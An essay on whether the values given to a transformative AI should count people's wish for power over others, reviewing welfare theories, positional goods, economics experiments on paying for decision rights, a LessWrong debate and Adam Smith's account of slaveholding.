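# Should the wish for power over others count in the values given to a transformative AI?

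## What is the question, and what terms does it need?

Some people want to decide what happens to other people, and some of them appear to want this for its own sake. Psychologists study how common the wish is. Philosophers disagree about whether fulfilling it does a person any good, and about whether it deserves any weight in judging which states of society are better. Developers who build an artificial intelligence (AI) to give people what they value must decide whether it should count the wish for power over others like any other wish, give it less weight or ignore it. The decision matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, because the aims of such a system could affect how everyone lives.

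An invented case helps separate the parts of the problem. A man rules a poor country of several million people. He commands its army and courts, decides how its people live, and has a large household to serve him, but his comforts are modest. The hospitals in his capital cannot treat his heart disease, the electricity fails most evenings, and he will probably die before he is seventy. He is offered the chance to move to a rich future and live there as an ordinary citizen. He would stay healthy far beyond seventy and have better food, housing and medicine than his treasury could ever buy. Nobody would harm him or punish him for his past, but nobody would obey him. He understands the offer, believes it, and turns it down.

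The promise of safety matters because a ruler may cling to office for fear of prison or death if he leaves. Such a ruler values power instrumentally, for what it brings. A thing has intrinsic value for a person who values it for its own sake. The man in the example is offered safety and every comfort, so he has few instrumental reasons to stay, but he would lose his subjects by leaving.

### Power over others

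Power over others is the ability to determine what happens to other people. Political theorists call it "power-over" and distinguish it from "power-to", the ability to do or obtain things (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, 2005). The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance that one party to a relationship gets his way even when others resist. For the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Thomas Hobbes defined power more broadly, as a person's present means to some apparent future good. A hermit with an axe has power in Hobbes's sense but not in Dahl's. The political theorist Steven Lukes later stressed that power is a capacity, which its holder may never use. On that view, a ruler has power over a village he has never given an order, so long as the village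 would have to comply if he did.

Power over others is different from control over one's own life. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* (Kim and May, 2025) presents a ten-item questionnaire that measures the two separately. Five items concern social power ("I dictate what others do", "People take orders from me") and five concern personal power ("I have full control over what I do"). Among 275 students at a US university, the correlation between the two was 0.01, so how much power students felt they had over others did not predict how much control they felt they had over their own lives. The correlation varied from sample to sample, so the two can be separate but are not always unrelated. In a sample of 244 US adults, average agreement on a seven-point scale was between 4.4 and 5.4 for the personal power items and between 2.7 and 3.4 for the social power items. The questionnaire measures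 how much power people believe they have, which is little evidence of how much they want.

The two kinds of power also differ in how many people can have them at once. All the citizens of a country can have a great deal of control over their own lives, but nobody can have much power over others unless those others give up some control over theirs. The ruler would keep his personal power in the rich future and might gain some, since he would no longer have to watch his generals.

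Prestige and wealth often accompany power, but a person can have either without power. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* distinguishes two routes to high rank, prestige and dominance, which are largely independent in both small traditional communities and North America. Prestige is the respect and deference that people freely give to someone with valued knowledge or skill. Dominance rests on aggression and intimidation, which produce fear and forced compliance. A celebrated violinist has prestige, and she loses it if her admirers change their minds. The ruler could also hope for prestige in the rich future if he became good at something that others value.

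Wealth is command over goods and services. It becomes power when its owner can grant or withhold things that other people value. *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake*, a comparison of children with other primates, reports a definition that distinguishes power from status by this control over other people's outcomes. A rich person among people who already have all they need can buy a great deal and still have little power over them.

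### Positional goods and creature comforts

A positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. Rank is the clearest example, since first place is worth something only if other people rank lower. Creature comforts are goods a person can enjoy regardless of what others have, such as food, warmth, health and a long life.

The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it clearly, and scholars now use it in several senses. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs Hirsch's own meaning as scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings and access to the seashore, although a person may value access to the sea without caring who else has it. The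 economist Robert Frank uses the term for goods whose value depends relatively heavily on comparison with others of the same kind, such as a good suit. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift use it for goods whose value to the holder depends on the holder's place in the distribution of the good. The definition in the previous paragraph is closest to theirs.

Power over others fits both Hirsch's account and that of Brighouse and Swift. Hirsch listed leadership jobs among his examples and thought leadership less enjoyable when shared. Brighouse and Swift give influence in a democratic contest as an example. A ruler must have more say over the citizens than they have over him.

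The boundary between positional goods and comforts is somewhat blurred. Brighouse and Swift call health a "latent" positional good, because a healthy job applicant has an advantage over a sick one. But people presumably want health mainly for itself, and Tyssedal notes that spending on it follows the pattern typical of goods that people do not judge by comparison.

Growth supplies comforts because better methods let the same amount of labour produce more of them. Hirsch called this part of the economy the material economy, and linked it to what an earlier economist, Roy Harrod, had called democratic wealth, the satisfactions that can reach everybody. Harrod contrasted this with oligarchic wealth, which only a minority can ever enjoy, such as mansions and private parks that need a large staff. Every household could not employ ten full-time servants, because the country would need ten servants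 for each household, and the servants have households too. Machines may one day do the cleaning and cooking, which would make those services comforts for all, but having people at one's command would remain limited to a minority.

Leadership posts face a similar limit. However much productivity rises, "not everyone can be President of the Company", as the reference entry *positional economy* puts it. Hirsch described the competition for such goods as a zero-sum game, in which one person's gain is another's loss. Tyssedal considers this description approximate, since it is exact only when supply cannot grow at all, and a government can always create a few more ministries. The competition can also leave people worse off overall. When more candidates pursue the same leadership jobs, they spend more years and money on qualifications, while the number of jobs stays much the same.

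Abundance makes the problem worse. In Hirsch's account, once growth has met most people's needs for food, clothing and shelter, they turn to wanting goods that growth cannot multiply. AI could take this much further, until everyone has plenty of comforts and the goods still scarce are largely positional. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an overview of proposals for the world after artificial general intelligence, also treats positional goods as zero-sum even under abundance. On its analysis, abundance will reduce conflict only if people care more about absolute gains than about relative position. The ruler cares more about relative position. Abundance would also weaken his hold on his country, because people who lack nothing have less reason to obey him in return for food.

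### Welfare, the social total and the aims of an AI

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, this differs from moral value. Giving to charity, for example, may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families.

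Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham judged a pleasure by its duration and intensity, and J. S. Mill added its quality, so that reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of basic animal pleasure. For a hedonist, power affects a ruler's welfare only through how it makes him feel. The best-known challenge to this view is Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give its user any experiences he liked for the rest of his life without his knowing he was in it. A hedonist has to accept that a ruler whose obedient subjects were all simulated would be as well off as one with real subjects, if the two felt the same. Many people reject this conclusion. Hedonists can answer that this intuition is unreliable, because people who value things other than pleasure tend to get more pleasure out of life.

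Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires come true. On this view, simulated subjects would not fulfill the ruler's desire, because he wants real ones. The view spread with welfare economics, since economists can observe choices more easily than they can measure pleasure. It has trouble with desires that seem to do a person no good. Derek Parfit imagined a free and always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. If each satisfied craving adds to welfare, the addict does very well. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, and others look to the life a person would want if fully informed. The latter would ask whether the ruler would still choose his throne if he fully understood what both lives were like.

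Objective list theorists hold that some things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, benefit people for reasons other than pleasure or satisfied desire. Perfectionists, one branch of these theorists, explain the list by appeal to human nature, so knowledge belongs on it if acquiring it is part of perfecting a human being. On an objective list theory, the dispute about the ruler is about whether power over others belongs on the list. Critics find such theories elitist because they imply that a thing can be good for someone who neither wants nor enjoys it. If pleasure is not on the list, a person can also want and enjoy something that does him no good.

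A social total is the sum, or another combination, of people's welfare, used to rank outcomes. Utilitarians use the plain sum. For *n* people with welfare levels *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the total is *W* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ, and the right action is the one that maximizes *W*. Other combinations give extra weight to people who are badly off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ruling raises the ruler's welfare by 5 units and lowers each subject's by 1. With three subjects, *W* rises by 2 if the ruler's gain counts and falls by 3 if it does not. With a million subjects, *W* falls steeply in both cases. Under the plain sum, leaving out the ruler's gain changes whether *W* rises or falls only when there are few subjects or each loses very little.

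Value specification is the statement, rule or learning procedure that sets an AI's aims. Developers might write the aims down, or have the AI infer them from what people choose and approve. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious procedure, extrapolated volition, in which the AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and looks for where those wishes agree. Any procedure that starts from people's wishes has to deal with the wish for rank, and Phil Goetz argued in 2010 that an AI cannot satisfy that wish for everyone.

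### Four separate questions

Arguments about the wish for power tend to mix four separate questions. One is whether people want power over others for its own sake. This is an empirical question, and psychologists have run experiments on it. An invented ruler's choices are not evidence that real people would choose the same way.

Whether such power benefits the person who has it is a question about welfare. On the simplest desire theory, it does if the ruler wants it. On every other theory, wanting power does not by itself show that having it is a benefit. Parfit's addict, for example, wants his drug every morning but seems no better off for getting it.

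Even if the ruler really is better off in power, it is still an open question whether his benefit should count in the social total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. One can accept that ruling is good for him and deny that this gives anyone else a reason to keep him in office. Those who want to count the benefit can answer that a total without it no longer includes everyone's welfare.

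Whether an AI should act on the wish also depends on practical matters. Someone who thinks the benefit counts might still want the AI to disregard it, for example because the AI could not tell sincere wishes from pretended ones, or because people would cultivate the wish if it brought them a larger share. Someone who gives the wish no moral weight might still make some allowance for it in the AI's aims to win the cooperation of people who hold power now.

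## Do people want power over others for its own sake?

The ruler in the invented case gives up health, comfort and perhaps decades of life to keep his subjects. Real people rarely reveal their motives so clearly, because power almost always brings other benefits. A minister draws a salary, a manager can steer her firm towards projects she believes in, and a warlord who keeps his army is safer than one who disbands it. Each may fight hard for the position while caring only about what it brings.

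Bertrand Russell wrote in 1938 that a person who wants power as an end picks whatever aim is most likely to win it. Such a person may therefore run for the same office and give the same speeches as someone who only wants a law enacted. Questionnaires do not separate the two motives well either, since someone who says she likes to influence people may mean that she likes the results.

Economists have therefore tried to design situations in which power brings no other benefit, such as money, esteem from onlookers, or protection from other people's decisions. They also have to account for the preferences of the person in charge about what others get. A generous person may pay for the right to set a stranger's earnings because she wants the stranger to have more, and would be just as happy if a computer raised them.

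### Controlling others and keeping them out

In the first experiments, keeping power over another player also protected people from that player's power over them. Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening reported in 2013 on a game in which a "principal" starts with the right to make a decision that affects both players and can hand that right to an "agent". Principals often kept it even when handing it over would have earned both players more. A year later, Björn Bartling, Fehr and Herz argued that risk aversion, concern for the other player and an illusion of control could not explain this, and concluded that people value decision rights in themselves.

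But a principal who keeps the decision both determines what happens to the agent and prevents the agent from determining what happens to her. Bartling and his co-authors acknowledged that they could not tell from their design which of these she was paying for.

In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) tried to separate the motives. They call it freedom when a person's own preferences determine what happens to him, power when his preferences determine what happens to someone else, and interference when someone else's preferences determine what happens to him. Their subjects were 244 students at the University of Cologne, half of whom bid for the right to pick a card. A bidder who won could pick the card that paid him best. If a bidder lost, the other player picked, and the bidder had an even chance of the high or low payoff.

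Suppose the high payoff is 85 points and the low one is 15. Winning raises the bidder's expected payoff from 50 to 85, so someone who cares only about points and does not mind risk should bid 35. The researchers measured each student's attitude to risk with separate lotteries, calculated what the student should have bid, and treated anything above that as the value of the right itself. That value was about 20% of the gap between the best and worst payoffs, or 14 points in this example.

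The experimenters then varied what the right included. The winner's card also decided whether the other player got a high or a low payoff in some rounds but not in others, and bids did not differ significantly between the two. In another version the winner had only one card to "choose", so winning gave him neither freedom nor power and only kept the other player from interfering. Bids stayed high. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of the bidders, depending on the version and the statistical model, and the evidence that bidders valued power for its own sake was weak.

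This seriously challenges the assumption that people who refuse to give up control always do so because they love ruling. The invented ruler may also have another reason to refuse. He now takes orders from nobody, but in the rich future he would have to obey laws made by other people, and perhaps he minds that more than losing his subjects. The difference matters for an AI that tries to give people what they want, because such an AI could protect everyone from interference at once.

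The experiment is weaker evidence that a taste for power does not exist. Someone who likes power a little and hates interference a lot counts only as averse to interference. The power on offer was also limited. In more than 98% of cases the player with the right to choose took the card that paid him most, so the effect on the other player was a by-product. To find out whether people enjoy deciding what happens to others, researchers have to hold the decider's own payoff constant and see whether she will still pay to decide.

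### Paying to choose between equally good outcomes

In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) tested whether people want power for its own sake, defining power as influence over the outcomes of others. They recruited 1,800 people online in June 2023, 300 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Portugal, Poland and Mexico. Herz also worked on both of the principal-agent studies. The first of the method's two steps removes any reason to care which outcome comes about.

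In the first step, a participant chooses ten times between two ways of paying two strangers. Option A always gives each stranger 2,000 points. Option B gives one of them 3,000 and the other an amount that changes from round to round. The participant herself gets 2,000 points whichever option she chooses, and 1,200 points are worth £1. Suppose she prefers B when the second stranger would get 1,500 points and A when he would get 1,300. A computer program narrows the range until it finds the amount, say 1,400, at which she values the two options equally.

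The researchers describe such choices with a simple formula. If the strangers get *x*₁ and *x*₂, the value of the outcome to the participant is

*u* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *γ*|*x*₁ − *x*₂|

where *γ* (gamma) is the weight she gives to equality. Option A is worth 4,000 to her because there is no gap to subtract. Option B is worth 4,400 minus *γ* times 1,600. The two are equal when *γ* is 0.25. Someone who cares only about the total has a *γ* of zero, and someone who wants nobody to end up below 2,000 has a *γ* of 1. The formula helps the program to decide which question to ask next, but for a participant who answers consistently it has no effect on the balance point itself.

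In the second step, the participant faces the same two options, now for two new strangers. She can choose between them herself or leave the choice to another participant, the delegate. Making the choice herself has a price, which varies over ten rounds and can be negative, meaning she receives a bonus for choosing. At a price of 100 points, she would end up with 1,900 if she chose and 2,000 if she delegated. She ranks the two options equally, so she loses nothing whichever one the delegate picks. The choice is private, so it wins her no admiration. Nobody else's decision affects her pay, so there is no interference to avoid. If she still pays, she must want to be the one who chooses.

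The method worked for 1,514 people. The researchers dropped the rest because they could find no point at which those participants ranked the options equally. Of the 1,514, 41.4% would pay to choose, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% would pay to avoid choosing. Those who wanted the power to choose would give up an average of 163.5 of their 2,000 points (8.2%, or about 14 pence). Those who wanted to avoid it would give up an average of 93.9 points (4.7%, or about 8 pence). The average across all 1,514 was 49.9 points in favour of choosing.

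The result could be inflated if the program missed some people's true balance point, because they might then have paid to secure the option they slightly preferred. But the average was only a little lower, at 43.9 points, among the 1,005 participants who gave fully consistent answers in the first step. For them, the program located the balance point to within about 10 points of one stranger's pay, and few people would give up 160 points of their own for a difference of that size. Random error in the second step could also have affected the result. But even if everyone who seemed to dislike choosing had answered at random, and just as many random answers fell on the other side of zero, about 23% of the sample would still have paid to choose.

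People who would pay more to choose also gave less weight to equality in the first step. They had a more favourable view of army rule and of a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections, and a less favourable view of democracy, but did not differ in their view of rule by experts. They also scored higher on social dominance orientation, a questionnaire measure of how far someone favours hierarchy and the dominance of some groups over others. These links held when the researchers controlled for age, income, education and personality, although some weakened when they also controlled for the weight given to equality.

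The links suggest that the task measures something relevant to politics and not just a quirk of online experiments. People who paid to choose also scored higher on average on a standard questionnaire about the motive for power, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Gomez-Martinez and Herz controlled for background and personality. They suggest that the questionnaire mixes the wish for power with the wish for what power brings. That may be right, but it still means that the questionnaire does not strongly support the new measure.

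### Do people just like choosing?

Someone who pays to pick between two equally good options might just enjoy picking things, and might pay just as readily to choose the colour of a stranger's receipt. In an earlier study relevant to this possibility, *Preferences for Power* (2017; published in a journal in 2020), Pikulina and Tergiman devised the Power Game and ran it with 288 students at Pennsylvania State University.

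In the first part of the game, a subject and her anonymous partner each receive $12.30 by default, but she can pay to set her partner's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30. The price changes from round to round and goes up to $2. In the second part, she only chooses between two fixed outcomes. For example, if she paid $1 in the first part to give her partner $15, she now chooses between receiving $11.30 while her partner gets $15 and both receiving the original $12.30.

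The comparison shows why she paid. If she wanted her partner to have $15, she should take the package, which has the same result at the same cost. If she paid only to be the one deciding, she should turn down the package and take her $12.30. In the 2019 version of the paper, about 28% of subjects fit only this second pattern. They gave up more than a tenth of their potential earnings for the right to decide, but nothing for the same result without that right. Counting subjects who also cared about their partner's earnings, about 36% had a taste for power. About 47% cared only about their own money.

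The two groups used their power differently. Of the subjects who cared about their partner's earnings, 93.8% always gave the maximum. Those who only wanted to make the decision gave amounts across almost the whole range, and the same person might be generous in one round and stingy in the next.

Pikulina and Tergiman took some trouble to exclude duller explanations. Subjects who declined to pay had to type a few characters on the next screen, so paying was not the only way to have something to do. No subject learned whether she was really the decider or the partner, which left little room for gratitude or revenge. The researchers also changed the game itself in three ways:

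- When they replaced the partner with a charity, hardly anyone still paid just to decide, although the range of choices was the same. People who simply enjoy choosing should have paid in both cases.
- When paying meant that a computer would pick the partner's earnings at random, the taste for power almost vanished. Subjects wanted to settle what another person got, and merely causing it to change did not attract them.
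- When they capped the partner's earnings at $12.30, so that a subject could only leave them alone or cut them, about as many people paid to decide, but they paid less.

The version with the computer may also help explain why Neri and Rommeswinkel found so little evidence that people want power for its own sake. Their bidders affected the other player without really deciding anything about him, and subjects in the Power Game did not pay for that kind of influence either.

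### Power over worthless points

Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, went further and let 193 undergraduates at the University of Arizona buy power that could make no material difference to anyone. In her money game, both players again start with $12.30, and the subject can spend up to $2 on power over the other player's earnings. In one round, each dollar spent lets the subject raise or lower those earnings by up to $2. In other rounds the range is wider or narrower, or allows only increases or only decreases.

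Subjects choose how much power to buy, so they can buy more than they use. Suppose a subject spends $1.50 in the round just described, which lets her move her partner's earnings up or down by as much as $3, and then raises them by $1. She could have done that for 50 cents, so the other dollar bought only options she did not take. On average, subjects left 24% of the power they bought unused. The figure was 13% in rounds where they could move earnings both ways and 34% in rounds where they could move them only one way.

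Gidseg also ran the same game with points in place of money. The points appeared on the partner's screen beside his earnings, but nobody could exchange them for anything. Subjects spent about 59 cents a round on power over points and about 60 cents on power over money. Wanting their partners to be richer or poorer can't explain the spending on points. A sceptic could still say that subjects were paying to send a small compliment or insult by raising or lowering their partner's score.

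Subjects also bought similar amounts of power whether or not their partner knew about it. In one version the partner saw the instructions and the subject's decision, and in another he learned only that someone in a different experiment had influenced his earnings. These subjects wanted power even without the fame and deference that often make office attractive.

Gidseg sorted her subjects into four types by what they did in the eleven rounds of the money game.

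| Type | Share | Behaviour in the money game | Average spent per round | Average change in partner's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capricious | 37% | Sometimes raised the partner's earnings, sometimes lowered them | $0.93 | +$0.40 |
| Benevolent | 28% | Raised them at least once, never lowered them | $0.56 | +$0.89 |
| Selfish | 24% | Bought power once or never | $0.03 | +$0.08 |
| Malevolent | 10% | Lowered them at least once, never raised them | $0.85 | −$1.11 |

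Capricious subjects, who raised their partner's earnings in some rounds and cut them in others, are the most informative type. Every round started from the same equal split, so a person with settled views about what her partner should earn would have no reason to do both. Capricious subjects also left more of their power unused than benevolent ones did. They seem to have wanted the power first and then looked for something to do with it. The types are not entirely stable, since only 62% of subjects would have fallen into the same type if Gidseg had used the game with points.

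Like Pikulina and Tergiman, she later offered subjects their own results as ready-made packages. Benevolent, malevolent and capricious subjects turned down their own result and took the equal split in at least 74% of the rounds in which they had bought power.

### How many people dislike power?

The studies disagree about how many people would rather not have power over others. Gomez-Martinez and Herz put the share at 18.8%, while Gidseg describes such people as very rare. In the Power Game, about 94% of subjects like power, care about the partner's earnings or care only about their own money. The other 6% or so either dislike power without caring what the partner gets or are people the researchers could not classify.

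Most of the disagreement probably comes from how each study looks for dislike of power. Gidseg looked for people who had declined to buy power but later accepted a package that cost them $1 and left their partner better off. These people wanted the result but had not been willing to bring it about themselves. She never offered her subjects money to take power. Her measure detects dislike only in people generous enough to give up a dollar, and it can't distinguish someone who hates deciding for others but prefers to keep her dollar from someone who is indifferent to power. Gidseg acknowledges that it must underestimate how many people dislike power.

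The Power Game offered a bonus for taking power only once, and it was only 25 cents. Anyone who disliked power but would have paid less than that to avoid it would have taken the money. In the six-country study, people who disliked power would pay about 8 pence, or roughly 10 US cents, to avoid it, so the Power Game would have missed many of them. Of the three studies, only the six-country study offered a full range of positive and negative prices, so its figure deserves the most trust.

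Even so, it measures reluctance to choose when someone else will choose instead. In the other two games, declining left an equal split in place and nobody had to decide. Some people may dislike being responsible for an unequal result and be glad to let someone else choose, but have no objection to power when the alternative is that nobody decides.

### Power and spite

Wanting to decide what happens to other people is different from wanting to hurt them, though the two are easy to confuse. A spiteful person wants someone else to be worse off, and would be just as satisfied if an accident caused the harm. Someone who wants power for its own sake wants to be the one who determines what happens to others, and may use that power kindly.

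Several experiments seem to show that spite is common. In "money-burning" games, subjects can pay to destroy part of another player's earnings, and many do. Pikulina and Tergiman cite studies by Zizzo and Oswald (2001), Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), and Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014). They also note the puzzling fact that subjects behave much less maliciously when they can only choose between two fixed outcomes, one of which costs them money and harms their partner.

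Their explanation is that burning games appeal to people who like power. In those games a subject chooses exactly how much another person loses, and can use that control only by destroying something. A subject who enjoys the control may look spiteful even if she cares little about the damage. When subjects choose between two fixed outcomes, they have little control to enjoy, and the apparent spite mostly goes away. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it compares different people in different games.

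Gidseg gave all her subjects some choices in which one option was worse for both players, such as $4.30 each instead of $7.40 for the subject and $16.60 for the partner. Malevolent subjects took the worse option 11% of the time, about as often as benevolent (10%) and capricious (12%) subjects. They had earlier paid to cut someone's earnings themselves, but when Gidseg offered them the same harm as a ready-made package, without the power, they turned it down in more than 97% of cases.

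There was some spite, however. Malevolent subjects who played for money first bought much less power when the game switched to points, which suggests that they cared about their partner's losses. Envy or a sense of fairness may explain some of this, because a subject who has just spent 85 cents on power has less than her partner, and cutting his earnings closes the gap. Whatever their motive, these subjects were a small group. Ten per cent of the sample only ever did harm, while 28% only ever helped. Malice cannot explain the helpers' wish for power, and they bought about as much power over worthless points as over money.

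### From strangers' earnings to ruling a country

These experiments are good evidence that many people value deciding for others even when it brings them nothing else. But the subjects only adjusted the pay of a stranger they would never meet, for a few minutes, at a cost of between a few pence and $2. The experiments don't show whether anyone would give up a long and comfortable life to decide for others, and we can't infer from someone giving up 8% of £1.67 whether she would give up 8% of her lifespan.

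Gomez-Martinez and Herz believe their figures are a lower bound, since a taste for power that appears in such a bare setting should be stronger where power is real. Some of the evidence supports them. Subjects in the Power Game paid less when the researchers narrowed the range of choices, and Gidseg's subjects, apart from the selfish type, bought more power when each dollar bought a wider range. But the taste could also be a small, fixed pleasure in having a say, which a committee seat would satisfy. None of these experiments varied how many people a subject controlled or for how long, so they can't show how fast the value of power grows with either.

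The power in these experiments also differs in kind from a ruler's. Rulers make people do things they would rather not do. Dahl defines power this way, but Gomez-Martinez and Herz deliberately leave this out of their definition. The strangers in these experiments had no say in their earnings. If the subject did not decide, a delegate or the rules of the game did, so nobody had to obey or lost any freedom when the subject took charge. A ruler's wish for power includes the wish to be obeyed, and subjects had no chance to pay for that. The experiments therefore measure a taste for deciding, which someone could have and still be unwilling to override another person's choices.

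The samples are another limit, because students and online workers are not representative of the people who seek high office. Those who value power most have the strongest reason to seek it. Gidseg's capricious subjects spent more on power than her benevolent ones, which suggests that an open contest for power would not favour the kindest candidates. She could not predict a subject's type from personality, politics or background. Subjects with more authoritarian attitudes, which she measured by asking what qualities matter most in a child, spent somewhat more on power, but the link did not meet her strict threshold for significance.

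Evidence about larger sacrifices has to come from outside the laboratory. Adam Smith, for example, thought slaveholders gave up profit for the pleasure of dominating others.

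## How much comfort would people give up for power or rank?

In 2010 several people on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued about whether it would be better to be a king in 4000 BC or a middle-class person today. The argument began with replies to Phil Goetz's claim that an AI cannot satisfy everyone's wish for rank. One participant said that an AI built on extrapolated volition would be terrible for people who already have high status. Another found that implausible, because it would mean such people cared more about making others miserable than about everything a world transformed by AI could offer them. This second participant thought that middle-class people today probably live far better than a king did six thousand years ago.

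This reply treats the wish for rank as a wish to hurt people, but the experiments on power and spite suggest that the two are mostly separate. It also left open how much comfort a person would trade for power. Another participant wrote that some people would probably value bossing others around, killing with impunity and keeping a harem more than a shower and a flushing toilet. Others brought up modern medicine and dental care. The doubter partly conceded the point about plumbing but said the argument did not apply to the future, where the benefits would include immortality and a much deeper understanding of everything.

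Goetz made what he called a wild guess that three quarters of people alive today would choose the king's life if asked, with a 50% confidence interval of 25% to 95%. When someone pointed out that this left an even chance that the true figure was outside that wide range, he admitted that he might have overcorrected for overconfidence. He also suspected that more people would prefer to be king than would say so, because they overestimate how much they would miss modern conveniences and because other people frown on the wish. The doubter answered that the comparison was with well-off middle-class people, since a poor person might well be better off as a king.

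Goetz asked whether anyone wanted to run a survey. Even with a good survey, it would be hard to isolate the wish for power, because a king also has the best food and housing of his time and takes orders from nobody.

The participants also disagreed about how much people differ. The doubter accepted that people value status but denied that anyone values it above everything else, arguing that evolution does not allow large, complex differences in what people want. But people could share the same motives and weigh them very differently. In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's six-country experiment, some subjects paid to make decisions for strangers, while others paid to avoid doing so.

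Whether kings once lived better than poor people do today depends on which comforts are compared. In a 2004 article that Econlib (2011) quotes, David Henderson and Charles Hooper argued that poor Americans live better in most ways than kings and queens did 200 years ago. Louis XIV of France needed a greenhouse to have oranges, which a poor American can now eat every day. Ritholtz (2015), in *Are the Poor Better Off Than King Louis XIV?*, calls a newspaper column's version of this argument technically correct but misleading. He opens with H. L. Mencken's joke that a man is wealthy if he earns a hundred dollars a year more than his wife's sister's husband. Child survival may also be a better example than oranges, since five of Louis's six children by his queen died in childhood, and many parents would probably give up a palace to avoid that.

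### Do dictators give anything up?

One participant in the LessWrong discussion cited Kim Jong Il, then the ruler of North Korea, as a real example of someone who had given up comfort for power. Opening the country would have made him and his people much richer, but he would have lost power and status, and he kept it closed. The participant guessed that Kim's comforts were only a decade or two behind those of the modern world.

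Others replied that Kim had given up hardly anything. He had good cognac and some 20,000 films, and he even had a South Korean director and an actress kidnapped to make films for him. Someone else pointed out that a dictator can live like a millionaire by extorting a few dollars each from a million destitute people. The participant who had proposed Kim conceded that the example was a bad one.

Another reply was that Kim may have had tactical reasons to look as if he cared only about power, since a ruler who seems irrational may get better terms from his enemies. His defender answered that this made sense only if the sacrifice was small, because nobody would give up great wealth just to keep up an act.

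Kim may also have kept the country closed because opening it could have ended in his trial or death, so his refusal does not show how much he would have given up for power itself. Unlike the invented ruler, real dictators seldom have only modest comforts or believe a promise of safety. Chiefs of small, poor communities would be better evidence, as one participant suggested, because they cannot extort enough to live like millionaires. But they too may fear what will happen to their families once they lose their position.

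### Did slaveholders pay for the pleasure of mastery?

Adam Smith described a much more common sacrifice of wealth for power. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he argued that slaves seem to cost only their keep but cost more than free workers in the end, because a person who can own nothing has no interest except to eat as much and work as little as possible. He thought people kept slaves anyway because they love to domineer and hate having to persuade those they think beneath them. Conversable Economist's *Adam Smith on Those Who Wish to Dominate Others* (2025) quotes the passage in reply to critics who think Smith assumed that everybody wants to trade.

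In his lectures, Smith traced slavery to a tyrannical disposition he considered almost natural to mankind, and he thought abolishing slavery completely was nearly impossible. He also expected growing wealth to make the problem worse because, as AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Slavery* explains, he believed a rich society could afford more slaves than a poor one. On this account, domination is a luxury that people buy more of once they have met their other needs.

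Economic historians have mostly concluded that Smith was wrong about the cost of slave labor, at least in the American South. If he had been right, the income that slaveholders gave up by not hiring free workers would measure how much they valued mastery. In an article for Econlib, Jeffrey Rogers Hummel distinguishes whether slavery was profitable for slaveholders from whether it was efficient. In 1958 the economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer estimated that buying a slave to grow cotton earned roughly what other investments did. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman put the average return at about 10% a year in *Time on the Cross* (1974). Their claim that slave plantations were also more efficient than free farms set off a long dispute, but few of their critics went back to arguing that slaveholders lost money.

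Hummel, quoted in Econlib's *Jeff Hummel on the Wealth of Slaves and Slave Owners*, says economic historians now agree that slavery slightly increased the output of cotton and other products. He adds that slavery could still have lowered total welfare, because slaveholders took their gains from people who were far poorer.

These findings remove most of the evidence that planters sacrificed income for power. If a planter earned as much from slaves as he could have earned from railway shares, profit alone could explain why he stayed in the business, though the findings don't rule out that he also loved domination. If the buyers who set the price of slaves cared only about profit, a planter who also enjoyed mastery paid nothing extra for it, so we don't know how much he would have paid.

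In Smith's account of the colonies, planters sacrificed less wealth for power than the famous passage suggests. He thought that sugar and tobacco planters could afford slaves but corn growers could not. In *(Anti)Economics of Slavery*, Silva (2021) contrasts his general claim that slave labour is expensive with the profits of those plantations. In *Adam Smith on Colonial Slavery* (2022), she argues that the love of domination cannot by itself explain slavery in the colonies. On her reading, Smith held that trade policy made sugar and tobacco extraordinarily profitable, and that these profits made slavery possible on such a scale, allowing planters to satisfy their desire for domination and still grow rich.

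### Half the income for a higher rank

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people directly what they would give up for rank by having them choose between pairs of imaginary worlds. In one pair, World A offered an income of $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and World B offered $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both, so anyone who chose World A would give up half of what they could buy in order to be ahead. Harvard Magazine reports that 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health took part and that 48% chose World A.

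Solnick and Hemenway (1998) found that people cared most about rank when asked about attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least when asked about holidays. Given a choice between two weeks off while others had one and four weeks off while others had eight, few people chose the two weeks.

Later surveys elsewhere, several of them listed in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, found a similar pattern. In a random sample of Swedes, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) found that people cared strongly about how their income and cars compared with others', but less about how their leisure and car safety did. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) found this concern strongest for houses and cars, weaker for income, and weakest, though still considerable, for holidays and insurance. People therefore seem more willing to give up income for rank than to give up rest or safety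 for it. That matters for the invented ruler, because in the rich future he could have health and a longer life as well as money.

All these surveys measure the value of income rank, or of rank in some other good. They do not measure power.

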